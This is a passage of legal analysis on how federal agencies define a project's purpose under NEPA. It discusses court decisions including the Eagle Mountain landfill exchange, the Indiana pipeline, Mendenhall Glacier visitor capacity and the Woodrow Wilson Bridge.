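Kaiser, a company that had mined iron ore in the California desert until 1983, wanted to turn its old mine into the largest landfill in the United States. The site was within a mile and a half of Joshua Tree National Park. Trains would bring most of the garbage from southern California, up to 20,000 tons a day, and the landfill would operate for 117 years. Kaiser needed land around the mine that belonged to the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), a federal agency. Kaiser offered 2,846 acres of its own land, in desert tortoise habitat, for 3,481 acres of public land and some other rights. BLM agreed in 1997, provided that Kaiser also paid $20,100.

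BLM's review gave the project four purposes: to meet southern California's long-term demand for landfill space, provide a long-term income from a landfill, find an economic use for the by-products of the old mine, and guide the development of the Townsite, a 429-acre settlement built for mine workers. In the Ninth Circuit's *National Parks & Conservation Ass'n v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010), Judge Harry Pregerson accepted the first as a proper purpose for BLM. He wrote that the other three belonged to Kaiser, which would get the income, own the by-products and benefit from developing the Townsite.

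These private aims limited the alternatives BLM considered in detail. It studied six, and all except no action involved a landfill. BLM also considered reducing the waste, mining old landfills to free up space, and putting the landfill elsewhere. Each could have helped meet the demand for landfill space, but BLM dropped them because they did not meet the project's objectives, which included Kaiser's. For example, a landfill in another county would not use the rubble at Eagle Mountain. The court held that BLM had adopted Kaiser's interests as its own and so had made approval of the exchange a foregone conclusion.

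Pregerson quoted Thomas's instructions in *Burlington* to consider the applicant's goals and the views of Congress, and agreed with them. But considering private goals, he wrote, was "a far cry" from letting them define the scope of the project. He also distinguished *Angoon*, where the Corps's own regulations called for it to consider alternatives that would meet the applicant's purpose, because BLM had no such regulation.

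Judge Stephen Trott dissented angrily. Kaiser had spent more than $50 million over twenty years, the record exceeded 50,000 pages, and in his view the project had been defeated by "interminable process". He argued that a private company had offered the government a proposal that would benefit both, so it was illogical to consider the private benefits in isolation. BLM had followed its statement of purpose with twelve pages on the shortage of landfill space in seven counties, and those pages did not mention Kaiser's hopes of profit. He also noted that the law required BLM to take account of Kaiser's objectives, citing *Burlington* and a Tenth Circuit decision about a ski resort.

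The twelve pages are good evidence for the first aim, because they show that the region needed somewhere to put its garbage. They do not show that the garbage needed to go into Kaiser's pits, the condition that ruled out the other places. Trott had a stronger argument when he pointed to the tortoise habitat that the public would gain from the exchange, since a recycling program or a landfill elsewhere would not have delivered it. But BLM had not listed habitat among the four aims. If it had named acquiring habitat as one purpose of the exchange, and compared other ways of acquiring it, the statement would have looked much less like a description of Kaiser's interests.

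The court also held that BLM's appraisal violated public lands law because it didn't consider the public land's value as a landfill site, so the exchange would have been legally flawed even with a perfect statement of purpose. The appraiser had valued most of the public land at about $77 an acre. A Los Angeles County sanitation district later agreed, conditionally, to pay over $8,800 an acre for the landfill property and its permits. The court also found the EIS's discussion of added nutrients in the desert soil too scattered to follow.

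In July 2010 the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the case (Middleton, 2010, *9th Circuit declines to rehear National Parks & Conservation Assoc. v. BLM*). Kaiser then asked the Supreme Court to hear it. The Justice Department had backed the project for years but opposed this request, according to *Yet another sign that the Obama administration really isn't "pro-business"*, a post by the Pacific Legal Foundation, which sided with Kaiser. The Court turned the case down in March 2011. Kaiser's petition had asked whether a court may cancel an agency's decision and send it back when that will not change the result, according to SCOTUSblog's *Kaiser Eagle Mountain, Inc. v. National Parks & Conservation Ass'n* (2011). It had not asked whose goals may define a project's purpose, and the Court's refusal did not settle that question. The Los Angeles sanitation authorities gave up on the site in 2013,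 and nobody has built the landfill.

### Do the circuits really disagree?

Losing parties twice told the Supreme Court in 2000 that the circuits disagreed over how to define a project's purpose, and the federal government denied it both times. In their August *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Knapp, Geier and colleagues defended a highway agency that had studied only twelve-lane replacements for a bridge near Washington. They argued that the Seventh, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits all applied the same rules: an agency must define its objective reasonably, must choose alternatives that are reasonable in light of it, and may not escape its duties by making the objective artificially narrow. The highway agency could not, for example, have ruled out ten lanes by declaring that its objective was to build a twelve-lane bridge.

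They also answered Thomas's worry about *Van Abbema* by pointing to *Simmons*, where the Seventh Circuit had since recognized that courts owe deference to an agency's definition of the goal. The agency therefore defines the goal in the Seventh Circuit too, and the court checks whether the definition is reasonable.

In December the government gave much the same answer for the Eighth Circuit, in a case about a new St. Louis runway. But in a footnote to *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Waxman, Schiffer and colleagues (2000) acknowledged a remaining difference. The D.C. Circuit had also doubted that an agency must consider alternatives to a private applicant's proposal if those alternatives would not be major federal actions. They left this question open because the runway case did not raise it. Knapp and colleagues had likewise called *Van Abbema* largely irrelevant to a bridge that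 the government itself wanted to replace.

So the government showed that the courts share a general rule, but it said little about private applicants, the subject on which Thomas and the Seventh Circuit had disagreed. It also had a reason to play down any conflict, since a conflict between circuits is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court takes a case. The Court declined to hear either case.

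The results of five leading decisions on applicants' goals are less far apart than the language suggests.

| Decision | Purpose the agency used | Ruling on the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *Angoon* (Ninth Circuit, 1986) | Move timber from the applicant's land safely and cheaply | Upheld |
| *Burlington* (D.C. Circuit, 1991) | Launch a cargo hub in Toledo and help its economy | Upheld |
| *Simmons* (Seventh Circuit, 1997) | Supply two users from one source | Rejected |
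| *Environmental Law and Policy Center* (Seventh Circuit, 2006) | Generate baseload power | Upheld |
| *National Parks* (Ninth Circuit, 2010) | Add landfill space and meet three of Kaiser's aims | Rejected |

The Seventh and Ninth Circuits each decided one case each way, so knowing the circuit would not have been enough to predict the result. In all five cases much of the purpose came from the applicant, so knowing that would not have been enough either. No court held that an agency must ignore what an applicant wants or that the applicant alone decides the purpose.

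The gaps in the agency's explanation are a better guide. In *Simmons*, the Corps gave no reason why two users had to share a source. At Eagle Mountain, BLM had plenty of evidence of a landfill shortage but no public reason for insisting on a use for Kaiser's rubble. In the Exelon case, by contrast, the purpose followed from the company's business and left several technologies to compare. In *Angoon*, the purpose made sense because timber cut on a particular piece of land has to leave from there.

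*Burlington* fits this pattern least well. Jobs were a reason to put the hub in Toledo, but the FAA did not test the airline's claim that no other airport would suit it. The Seventh Circuit would probably have asked for more. In *Simmons*, it required the Corps to examine separate water supplies once the landowners had named a plausible one, and Burlington's opponents had named Fort Wayne, where the company already operated. The FAA might still have won in that court by arguing that the Port Authority was the applicant and that a hub in Fort Wayne could not create jobs in Toledo. But the *Simmons* court did not let an applicant's contract with a third party settle the project's purpose, and it probably would not have let an airline's letter settle it either.

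It is less clear how the D.C. Circuit would have decided *Simmons* and Eagle Mountain. It might also have rejected the purpose in *Simmons*, since Thomas told agencies to look hard at the relevant factors and the Corps had not looked at this one. Eagle Mountain would have been a closer case. Thomas's instruction to weigh the applicant's goals favors Kaiser, but his instruction to consider Congress's views does not obviously help, because the law on land exchanges requires BLM to ensure that an exchange serves the public interest well and does not mention promoting landfills.

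The courts therefore differ mainly over how thoroughly an agency must check an applicant's claim that only its own project will work. This disagreement is narrower than whether the applicant's goals or the general goal should define the purpose, but it can decide a case. It matters most when the applicant has already compared the alternatives privately, as Burlington had with its 17 sites, and the agency sees only the applicant's choice.

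## How far may an agency's legal powers narrow the purpose?

A purpose can also be narrow because the agency's authority is narrow. In *Burlington*, Thomas relied partly on the FAA's lack of power to choose where airports go. The D.C. Circuit has changed its approach to such limits. In 1972 it held that the Interior Department had to discuss an option that only Congress or the President could adopt. In 2025 it held that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could not lawfully define a pipeline's purpose broadly enough to include wind farms and batteries.

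### Oil leases and import quotas

On June 4, 1971, President Nixon sent Congress a message on energy and clean air that covered about twenty areas of policy. In one passage, he directed the Interior Department to lease more of the seabed for oil and gas. The department planned a lease sale of about 80 tracts, covering almost 380,000 acres, off eastern Louisiana. Three conservation groups sued, and a district judge blocked the sale.

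The department's EIS openly described the damage that drilling could do to the coast and its fisheries. It also listed eight other ways to obtain energy, such as importing more oil, but omitted their environmental effects as "beyond the scope of this statement". Federal quotas limited oil imports at the time, and Interior had no power to lift them. The government argued that an agency has to discuss only the options it can adopt itself.

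The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Morton* (Leventhal, 1972). One of Judge Harold Leventhal's reasons was that an EIS goes to the President and Congress, who could change the quotas, as well as to the official who signs the leases. The sale was also part of a coordinated national plan. If several agencies each carry out part of such a plan, and each compares only the measures it controls, nobody compares the parts with one another. Leventhal quoted a Senate report on NEPA that criticized environmental decisions made in "small but steady increments".

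He would have accepted a single study from a body with wider responsibility, such as the energy subcommittee of Nixon's Domestic Council. No such body had written one, so Interior had to do the work when it took the first step. Interior also could not dismiss an option on the grounds that it solved only part of the problem, because importing some more oil might allow a smaller lease sale.

Leventhal also limited what an agency had to discuss. He held that Interior had said enough about oil shale and geothermal energy, because the sale was meant to address a shortage in the mid-1970s and those sources would contribute little before 1980. An agency did not have to dwell on options that would require, for example, repealing the antitrust laws. It could also cite other agencies' studies instead of doing its own.

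Judge George MacKinnon, dissenting in part, replied that Interior had already scheduled the sale for February 1972 and that Nixon's message had brought it forward by less than three months. He thought it unsound to hold the department responsible for the whole energy program when it was carrying out a "microscopic portion" of it. In his view, an EIS is mainly for the officials who review and make the decision at hand. He also thought Congress had settled the need for offshore oil in 1953. He conceded that Interior could easily have added some of the missing discussion.

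That discussion might have helped the government. The EIS implied that tankers routinely discharged far more oil than drilling spilled, which would count against importing more oil. Leventhal objected that Interior had not said this explicitly. The Secretary then withdrew the sale. If he had not, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1972), the ruling would have required a full review of federal energy policy, though Leventhal expected Interior to manage a reasonable discussion "without undue delay".

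### The statute as a guide

An agency usually acts under some law besides NEPA, and that law has its own objectives. In *City of New York v. United States Department of Transportation* (Newman, 1983), the Second Circuit used those objectives to decide which alternatives mattered.

In 1976 New York City banned shipments of spent nuclear fuel unless its health commissioner issued an emergency certificate. All roads off Long Island pass through the city, so the island's reactors sent their spent fuel across Long Island Sound to Connecticut by barge. In 1981 the Department of Transportation issued a national rule that put such shipments on interstate highways and overrode local bans. The department's environmental assessment covered nine alternatives, all about highway transport, but the city wanted the department to consider barges.

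Judge Jon Newman explained how the alternatives depend on the objective. If the aim is safer trucking, the department should compare routes, equipment and driver qualifications. If the aim is safer transport of any kind, the department should also consider barges. If the aim is less exposure to radiation, it might also consider sources of power that produce less spent fuel.

Newman chose among these aims by looking to the law that authorized the rule. He called statutory objectives a "sensible compromise" between the narrow aims an agency might pick to limit its alternatives and "hopelessly broad societal objectives". He also warned that courts would not let an agency narrow its objective artificially to avoid considering relevant alternatives. A statute helps because an agency can't reword it to suit a particular project.

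The court upheld the rule partly because the Hazardous Materials Transportation Act let the department set an acceptable level of safety for each mode of transport and did not require it to compare modes. Newman also reasoned that the department could consider fewer alternatives because it had found no significant environmental effect, and that barging around one city was no substitute for a nationwide highway rule. The Act also let a city apply to keep its own rule if that rule was at least as safe and did not unreasonably burden commerce, and the department could consider barges when it reviewed such an application.

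### A pipeline for two gas turbines

The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to an agency's powers in *Citizens Action Coalition of Indiana, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Rao, 2025). CenterPoint Energy, an electric utility in southwestern Indiana, wanted to replace coal-fired units at its A.B. Brown plant. Every three years, Indiana requires utilities to write a resource plan that weighs the cost, reliability and environmental impact of their power sources. CenterPoint's 2016 plan combined solar power with an 850-megawatt gas unit that would run when solar output was low.

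The state's utility commission refused to approve the gas unit. It found that CenterPoint had not adequately considered alternatives to gas, and that the unit could limit the utility's flexibility later. CenterPoint then added wind power to the plan and cut the gas to two turbines totalling 460 megawatts. The commission approved the turbines as a reasonable, least-cost way to support the plan.

Texas Gas Transmission, a pipeline company, asked FERC to approve a 24-mile pipeline from Kentucky across the Ohio River to fuel the turbines. In its EIS, FERC defined the purpose as letting CenterPoint use "flexible natural gas combustion turbines" to support its new wind and solar power. FERC considered using existing pipelines, but they would have needed expansions that could do more damage than the new pipeline. It also considered another route, which would have done at least as much damage as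 the proposed one.

Citizens Action Coalition, an environmental group, wanted FERC to consider batteries, energy efficiency and more wind and solar power. The group proposed that the purpose instead be "supporting a grid increasingly powered by renewable energy sources". FERC's purpose also mentions renewable energy, but it specifies the gas turbines, which need fuel that batteries and solar panels cannot supply.

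Judge Neomi Rao upheld FERC's purpose as reasonable because the application was for a pipeline and Indiana had already chosen the turbines. She also wrote that FERC "could not lawfully" adopt the group's version. Congress has authorized FERC to approve interstate gas pipelines but denied it jurisdiction over plants that generate electricity, and states choose their own mix of power sources. On Rao's reasoning, a purpose broad enough to include solar power would have FERC reopen a choice that Congress left to Indiana.

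She cited Thomas's instruction in *Burlington* to consider the views of Congress, but she treated the statute as the outer limit of the purpose. In the New York case the statute had been a guide, and Newman noted that the Department of Transportation could have chosen to provide for barging in its rule.

The group also argued that FERC should have studied non-gas options as part of the no-action alternative, since CenterPoint might turn to them if it had no pipeline. Rao limited that analysis to what CenterPoint and the state would probably do. They had already judged batteries and other non-gas sources inferior on reliability, cost and feasibility, so FERC could expect them to keep burning fossil fuels in some other way or to find another pipeline.

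The group also cited *Morton* for the idea that an agency must look beyond its own powers. Rao answered that the D.C. Circuit had limited *Morton* to its facts in *City of Alexandria, Virginia v. Slater* (1999), the case about the twelve-lane bridge near Washington. Nixon's plan had called on several agencies to solve a national problem, whereas the pipeline was a discrete project under one agency. Leventhal had similarly contrasted the energy plan with "a single canal or dam".

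The Indiana pipeline was also part of a larger plan to close coal units and add wind, solar and gas. A firmer distinction between the cases is who could have used the missing information. Congress and the President could have lifted the import quotas. In Indiana, the state and the utility were the ones who decided which power sources to use, and they had already decided.

### What could FERC have done with the information?

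Choosing an option is different from studying it. FERC can't order a utility to build a solar farm, but describing one in an EIS would not bind Indiana to anything. Interior couldn't lift the import quotas, but Leventhal still required it to discuss their removal. FERC's lack of power to choose solar power therefore doesn't fully explain why it may not adopt a purpose that would bring solar into the study. A full explanation also needs a reason why FERC could make no proper use of what it learned. Rao quoted *Sabal Trail*, a 2017 decision in which the D.C. Circuit said that when an agency has no legal power to prevent an environmental effect, "there is no decision to inform".

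But FERC did have to decide whether to approve the pipeline. The law requires it to weigh a pipeline's public benefits against its harms. *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Cumberland Project* (2024), a FERC order on another pipeline, describes the agency's policy for doing so. The policy includes criteria for judging whether a project is needed and takes account of the risk of overbuilding. If batteries could do the turbines' job, the pipeline would bring less benefit. Buckley's dissent in *Burlington* had made a similar point about the FAA's power to refuse the Toledo plan.

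The strength of this argument depends on how much discretion FERC has to refuse a pipeline. Rao acknowledged that under *Sabal Trail* FERC may refuse one because of its direct or indirect emissions. But she doubted that FERC could give decisive weight to emissions from a power plant outside its jurisdiction, or judge the public interest in a way that discourages natural gas. If she is right about the Natural Gas Act, a study of solar power would have had little bearing on FERC's decision, though it could have mattered if FERC has more discretion than she thought.

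The court did let FERC look at the wider plan when weighing the pipeline's benefits. FERC considered the emissions that Indiana would avoid by closing the coal units, although Citizens Action argued that those units would close anyway. Rao found this reasonable because the plan depended on a supply of gas and FERC had also disclosed the turbines' gross emissions. But FERC did not have to say whether a plan without gas would avoid more emissions, which someone reading about the coal closures might want to know.

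These facts make a good case for the limit. Indiana's commission had rejected a gas proposal because the study of alternatives was weak, and it approved a smaller one after CenterPoint considered other options. A federal study would have repeated much of that work. If FERC had disagreed with the result, it would have had to set its own study aside or use its power over a pipeline to override the state on power plants. Four months after Rao's opinion, the Supreme Court showed a similar concern about the reach of reviews in *Seven County*, holding that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects.

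Studying options outside an agency's control also takes time, and it can be hard to know where to stop. Newman pointed out that if the Department of Transportation had to compare trucks with barges for New York, it would presumably have to make similar comparisons for many other places, which would make it almost impossible to issue national rules.

Indiana's comparison may not have fully substituted for a federal one. A "least-cost" option is not necessarily the least harmful, and Rao gave no environmental figures for the options the state rejected.

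### When each reviewer takes the last choice as given

Rao's conclusion about FERC's powers does not depend on how well Indiana reviewed the plant. Suppose the state commission had approved the original 850-megawatt unit despite the weak study. FERC would still have had no jurisdiction over power plants, so it would have taken the larger unit as given and compared ways to bring gas to it. NEPA could not have corrected the state's review, because it applies only to federal agencies.

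A longer chain of approvals can make the gap even harder to see. Suppose a utility picks gas out of habit and its state approves the choice without considering alternatives. FERC then compares pipeline routes, and the Army Corps, considering a permit for the river crossing, compares a trench with a tunnel. Both federal reviews may be careful, and together may run to thousands of pages, but nobody has compared gas with another source of power. In the set model, each choice becomes a condition that all later options must meet, even if nobody tested that choice.

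Going back also gets harder with time. Rao observed that utilities often take irrevocable steps before they have all their approvals. She used this to argue that FERC should accept the plan as it stood, but it also supports making the comparison early.

In January 2024 FERC approved a project with less evidence of need than the Indiana pipeline had. Transco, a pipeline company, planned to carry gas from Texas to Louisiana and had a contract with one customer, EOG Resources. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants Certificate to Transco's Texas to Louisiana Energy Pathway Project* (2024), Commissioner Allison Clements objected that the contract showed EOG's "need (or at least desire)" for the service but not a benefit to the public. Transco had not said who would ultimately use the gas. Her objection concerned public need under the Natural Gas Act, not alternatives under NEPA, but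 on her account FERC had nothing like Indiana's resource plan to rely on.

A comparison can also be missing because an agency postpones it, as happened in New York. After the 1983 ruling, the U.S. Department of Justice told the Supreme Court in its *Motion to Dismiss or Affirm* that the city could still argue for barges by applying to keep its ban. The city applied in December 1984 and submitted a study by a consultant, who identified three ferry or barge routes across the Sound and concluded that they met both of the Act's conditions.

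The Department of Transportation refused the city's application in September 1985 without deciding whether barges were safer than trucks. It said the city first had to prove exceptional circumstances, meaning physical conditions unique to New York that made the national rule inadequate there. Connecticut, where the fuel would land, had fought the proposal, and its attorney general was "obviously delighted", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won't Let New York City Block A-Waste*.

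The city sued again and won in *City of New York v. United States Department of Transportation* (Cedarbaum, 1988). Judge Cedarbaum found that the Act contained only two conditions, safety and the burden on commerce, and that the department had no authority to add a third. She ordered it to judge the application on those two conditions. She also noted that the department had told the Second Circuit it would consider barging at this stage. The department still had not made the comparison almost eight years after issuing the rule.

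Cedarbaum could order one because the Act made safety a condition of the exemption. Indiana's planning law had likewise given the state commission a reason to send CenterPoint back to look at alternatives. Without such a duty at some stage, a comparison that an agency leaves to others may never be made.

Leventhal's approach would have guarded against this with little extra work, because an agency could cite an existing study and would have to do more only if none existed. For the A.B. Brown pipeline, FERC might have needed only to summarize what Indiana had compared and why it chose gas. Under Rao's approach, FERC would have no duty to compare other sources of power even if Indiana had never done so.

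## Can a forecast, target or technical standard narrow the purpose too far?

FERC's purpose for the Indiana pipeline named gas turbines, so readers could see why batteries did not qualify. A purpose can also exclude alternatives without mentioning a technology, site or design. Suppose the county with the flooded hospital road asks for a crossing that will carry the traffic expected in 2050 without delays. That wording does not favor a bypass over the old route, but if the forecast is high enough, raising the existing two-lane road will not qualify. A clinic on the near side of the river would not qualify under any forecast, because it would not carry traffic.

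Agencies often have good reasons to use forecasts, targets and technical standards, and courts have accepted several of them. The clearest recent exception is a forecast of tourism in Alaska.

### A million visitors to Mendenhall Glacier

The visitor center at Mendenhall Glacier, near Juneau, is the most visited summer attraction in Alaska. The U.S. Forest Service, which manages the area, does not limit people who come on their own, but a company that brings clients needs its permission. The agency sets a visitor capacity, which is the number of visits the area can take in a season without losing the qualities it is meant to have. It then allots a share of those visits to commercial operators.

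In December 2023 the Forest Service approved a second building (a welcome center), more parking, better trails and some public cabins. When finished, the work would raise capacity around the visitor center from 544,890 visits a year to 999,000, with 87 percent of them for commercial operators. Katharine Miller, who owns property beside the access road and hikes and skis in the area, sued without a lawyer. Judge Sharon Gleason ruled for her on the project's purpose and its alternatives in the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska's *Order on Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

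The stated purpose was to update infrastructure and create recreation opportunities that "can accommodate projected future visitor use" while protecting the area's beauty. The projection, given earlier in the same part of the EIS, was that visits would grow by about 2 percent a year for 30 years and reach a million a year by 2050.

The Forest Service studied six alternatives besides no action. All six included new buildings, parking and trail work, and assumed 2 percent growth. They differed in how many years of growth they allowed for.

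| Alternatives | Years of 2% growth | Yearly capacity around the visitor center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no action) | None | 544,890 |
| 4 | 15 | 752,000 |
| 3 and 6 | 20 | 830,000 |
| 2, 5 and 7 | 30 | 999,000 |

In the set model, every option had to leave room for 2 percent growth. The Forest Service could therefore offer half a dozen plans without testing the premise they shared.

### Why the forecast was a policy choice

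The government's lawyers denied that the growth rate was part of the purpose, because the purpose statement itself contained no number. Gleason read the phrase "projected future visitor use" as referring to the projection in the earlier passage, and the Forest Service's lawyer agreed at the hearing that it did.

The lawyers also argued that the 2 percent rate was a fact the agency had estimated from data, not a policy it was carrying out. Gleason disagreed, because the rate described expected growth in tourism to Juneau. Visits to the glacier would grow at the same rate only if the Forest Service's permits let companies bring enough people, so the forecast depended on the agency's own decisions. The government had no data showing that independent visitors alone could push the total to a million. The EIS expressed doubt that taxis, ride-hailing and city buses could meet the demand, and the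 nearest bus stop was a mile and a half from the visitor center.

A demand forecast estimates how many people want to visit, but someone still has to decide how many to admit. Gleason found that the Forest Service had made that decision in the purpose statement by assuming that virtually every cruise passenger who wanted a commercial trip to the glacier should be able to take one. The agency then considered limiting visitor numbers but dismissed the idea because it would not meet the purpose of accommodating more visitors.

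The same distinction helps explain why Miller lost her claim that the EIS should have studied how a million visitors would burden Juneau's sewage and waste systems. Gleason ruled that the project did not appear to be the cause of increased tourism to the city. Tourists would arrive in Juneau with or without a new welcome center, but the number who reached the glacier depended heavily on permits.

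The Forest Service also relied on its legal duties. Its rules call for managing the area "principally for recreation use substantially in [its] natural condition", and its lawyers took recreation to mean letting in everyone who wanted to come. Gleason thought an agency could also serve recreation by limiting the number of visitors to give them a better visit. She contrasted the glacier with an airport terminal near Los Angeles, where the Ninth Circuit had let the Federal Aviation Administration define its purpose as meeting passenger demand. Congress had declared that artificial restrictions on airport capacity are not in the public interest, but had made no similar declaration about glaciers.

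Gleason held that the purpose was unreasonably narrow to the extent that it required the area to absorb all the projected growth, and that the range of alternatives therefore violated NEPA. She ruled four months after the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County* to defer to agencies, and she quoted that instruction. The Forest Service won on the three other claims.

The alternatives varied more than their common growth rate suggests. The plan also lengthened the main season from 153 days to 214, to match the arrival of cruise ships from April to October. Over the longer season, the lowest capacity averages about 3,510 visits a day, slightly fewer than the 3,560 that the existing capacity allows. A slower forecast might not have changed the range much. Growing the existing capacity by 1 percent a year for 30 years would give about 734,000 visits, close to the 752,000 in Alternative 4.

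But no alternative improved the facilities without raising the yearly capacity. The no-action alternative kept the existing capacity but also the crowding, so someone who wanted more toilets and sounder trails without more tour buses had no option to support.

The forecast also deserved testing. In its 2018 master plan, the Forest Service expected visits to Juneau to grow by 2 to 4 percent a year, with possible periods of much faster growth, so the forecast's 2 percent was at the bottom of that range. The agency also expected the glacier to retreat out of sight of the existing visitor center by 2050, the year visits were supposed to reach a million. People may still come for the bears, the salmon and new viewpoints, but fewer might, and using several growth rates would have allowed for that possibility.

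### What the court did about it

The parties then argued over whether to cancel the approval. For the government, Gustafson and Norman (2025), in *Defendants' Supplemental Brief on Remedy*, offered a new purpose of serving existing conditions better and considering "if and how" the area might accommodate more of Juneau's visitors. The word "if" matters because it allows the answer to be no. They also suggested giving every alternative the same 30-year horizon and varying the growth rate, but they described this as a range of *increased* visitor numbers. A study limited to increases would leave out the option of holding the total steady.

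They argued mainly that the facilities were needed even if the agency never issued another commercial permit. The visitor center dates from 1962 and was meant for about 23,000 people a year. On some days in 2025, about 6,000 people came to the recreation area, and staff counted more than 1,900 in the building on one day that August. Trails were eroding, and visitors were meeting bears at close range.

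Existing crowding was a strong argument for keeping the plan, but it weakens the case for the original purpose. If the crowding justified the building work, the purpose did not need the forecast. The Forest Service could have made relieving the crowding the purpose and compared the number of visitors across alternatives.

In May 2026 the court left the plan in force. According to KTOO's *Federal court decides not to scrap Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center improvement plan* (2026), the court agreed there was a "serious possibility" that the Forest Service would reach the same decision again, because the center was already overcrowded. It ordered the agency to clarify the purpose and consider a range of growth projections. The Forest Service had secured $25 million for the project and already spent about $3 million on architecture and engineering. KTOO also reported that the agency has no consistent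 way of counting visitors but estimates about 700,000 a year, well above the official capacity.

Gleason's order does, however, require the Forest Service to keep its promise not to increase commercial use permits until it has told the court that it has complied, as quoted in the Juneau Empire's *Federal court allows Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center project to proceed after lawsuit* (2026). The agency must report on its progress every six months, and the first report was due in November 2026.

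So construction may proceed, but the part of the decision that depended most on the forecast has to wait. Miller had wanted the whole plan thrown out, and the agency may still adopt the same capacity with a fuller explanation. KTOO's *Federal lawsuit could scrap Mendenhall Glacier Visitor Center improvement plan* quotes her as saying that the agency needed to explain why growth was "better than figuring out a better carrying capacity". The new study should at least have to address that question.

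### One traffic target, two opposite opinions

A target is openly a choice, so an agency that sets one can hardly claim to be reporting a fact. In a dispute over Highway 1 at Carmel-by-the-Sea, California, the same Ninth Circuit panel ruled both ways on a target within a year.

Highway 1 narrows to two lanes near Carmel, and in 1990 that stretch carried an average of 40,000 cars a day. Local people had argued for forty years over whether to widen it or build a new road through Hatton Canyon, an undeveloped valley with wetlands and native Monterey pines. Engineers grade traffic flow from Level of Service A (free-flowing) to F (stop-and-go or close to it), and the existing road was at E.

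In 1986, state and federal highway agencies published a draft review that gave the project's purpose as improving the road's capacity and reducing conflicts at junctions and driveways. It didn't require a particular level of service. In the final version, five years later, the agencies added that the project should provide Level of Service C for the next 20 years "in order to be a reasonable expenditure of public funds". They chose a freeway through the canyon, at about $33.5 million. Only widening the existing road would have cost between $3.7 million and $11.2 million, but none of the options for doing so would have reached Level of Service C.

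The challengers won at first. Beezer (1996), in *City of Carmel-by-the-Sea v. United States Department of Transportation*, found that the agencies had listed their options under a broad purpose, then narrowed the purpose until only one of those options could meet it. He said they should have either looked for new options that could reach level of service C or returned to the original purpose. Whether they had meant to fix the outcome did not matter. Beezer did not object to the target itself. If C had been the goal from the outset, he wrote, the agencies could have left out the widening options, but they would have had to show that nothing else could come close to C.

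The court withdrew that opinion in August 1997 and replaced it with another, also by Judge Robert Beezer, which ruled for the agencies on the purpose. Beezer (1997), in *City of Carmel-by-the-Sea v. United States Department of Transportation*, wrote that the target should have surprised nobody, because the draft had mentioned that the county's transportation commission regarded C as the minimum acceptable level, and the challengers' own consultants had acknowledged it as a project goal. The consultants had also argued that many places tolerate D, but Beezer answered that this did not make C unreasonable. A year earlier he had called the target the dominant criterion, but he now described it as one goal among several, including safety, cost and the environment.

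He added that the freeway was not the only option to reach C, because Alternative 7 did too. But Alternative 7 combined the canyon freeway with a wider Highway 1, so both options that met the target put a freeway through the canyon. The target therefore left no choice about whether to build one there, which was the question that had divided Carmel for decades.

A better reason for the result is that the agencies used the target to help rank the options, but not to exclude the widening options from the study. Readers could see what each widening option would cost and how far short of C it would fall. They could also see that the freeway would remove almost 12 acres of wetland and an estimated 13,150 of the canyon's 57,400 pines. Anyone who thought a faster drive wasn't worth that loss could make the case from the agencies' own figures.

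The 1996 opinion has no legal force, but its concern about timing is still sensible. An agency that narrows its purpose after seeing how the options perform can choose a threshold that its preferred option meets. The 1997 opinion eased that concern by finding that the draft had included the target, so commenters could challenge it before the final decision.

### Twelve lanes across the Potomac

The Woodrow Wilson Bridge case resembles the glacier more closely, because all seven construction options in the final review had twelve lanes. They differed mainly in their bridge and tunnel designs. Opponents wanted a ten-lane crossing, which would have been a large improvement on the existing six lanes. The district judge agreed that the Federal Highway Administration should have studied a ten-lane option in full.

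The D.C. Circuit reversed in *City of Alexandria, Virginia v. Slater* partly because the forecast had a basis in a federal statute, which required the agency to plan for the traffic needs that would exist twenty years after approval, in this case in 2020. No statute required the Forest Service to make room at Mendenhall for everyone expected to come.

The agency had also examined the option it left out. Its studies indicated that the opponents' preferred ten-lane design could handle less than half as many vehicles per hour as the twelve-lane plan, with much longer rush-hour queues and markedly higher accident rates. The district judge had relied instead on a daily capacity of 295,000 vehicles, which nearly matched the forecast. The appeals court replied that this figure assumed traffic flowed evenly around the clock, and that the crossing time at rush hour was what mattered.

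The agency could estimate that the narrower bridge would have spared 1.6 acres of parkland and 12.9 acres of natural resources along the whole corridor. Those figures suggest that requiring more than ten lanes did little environmental harm, at least by the agency's own count. In *Simmons*, the Corps never produced such an estimate for separate water supplies.

The forecast was less solid than the outcome implies. The appeals court put expected traffic in 2020 slightly above 295,000 vehicles a day, whereas the district judge, Sporkin (1999), in *City of Alexandria, Va. v. Slater*, put it at around 275,000 and said that this traffic might require up to 18 lanes. If so, twelve lanes was also a compromise, and the question was how much congestion to accept. Traffic also depends partly on the road, since a wider bridge can attract drivers who would otherwise take another route or stay at home.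 A highway forecast is therefore partly circular, in the same way as the glacier's.

The circularity was stronger at Mendenhall, though, because the Forest Service itself issued the permits that would bring most of the growth. The bridge already carried more than twice the traffic it was designed for, and its structure was expected to be unsound by 2004. Mendenhall was already crowded too, but every plan the Forest Service studied for relieving that crowding also made room for at least 15 more years of growth.

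### Safety after the fires

Some criteria, such as safety, are not numerical. After wildfires in 2020 and 2021, the Forest Service approved projects to cut down burned trees on national forest land in California. It gave priority to safety in its statement of purpose. The only alternatives it studied in detail were cutting the trees and taking no action.

In *American Whitewater v. United States Forest Service* (2025), a Ninth Circuit panel upheld the agency's choice to put safety first. It cited the 1997 Carmel opinion and ruled that this choice was reasonable even if it narrowed the range of alternatives. The agency had explained why the other options were inconsistent with the purpose.

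The decision is weak support for using safety to rule out alternatives in general. It is unpublished and not binding precedent, and the challengers had conceded that the purpose statement was not unreasonably narrow. The panel also did not describe the options that the Forest Service had rejected. In principle, a safety purpose allows several options. An agency can protect people from a falling tree by felling it, closing the road beneath it or keeping campers away. If the purpose were to remove dangerous trees, only felling would qualify. An agency that relies on a safety purpose should be able to explain why less destructive ways of protecting people would fail.

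### When the favored option fails the test

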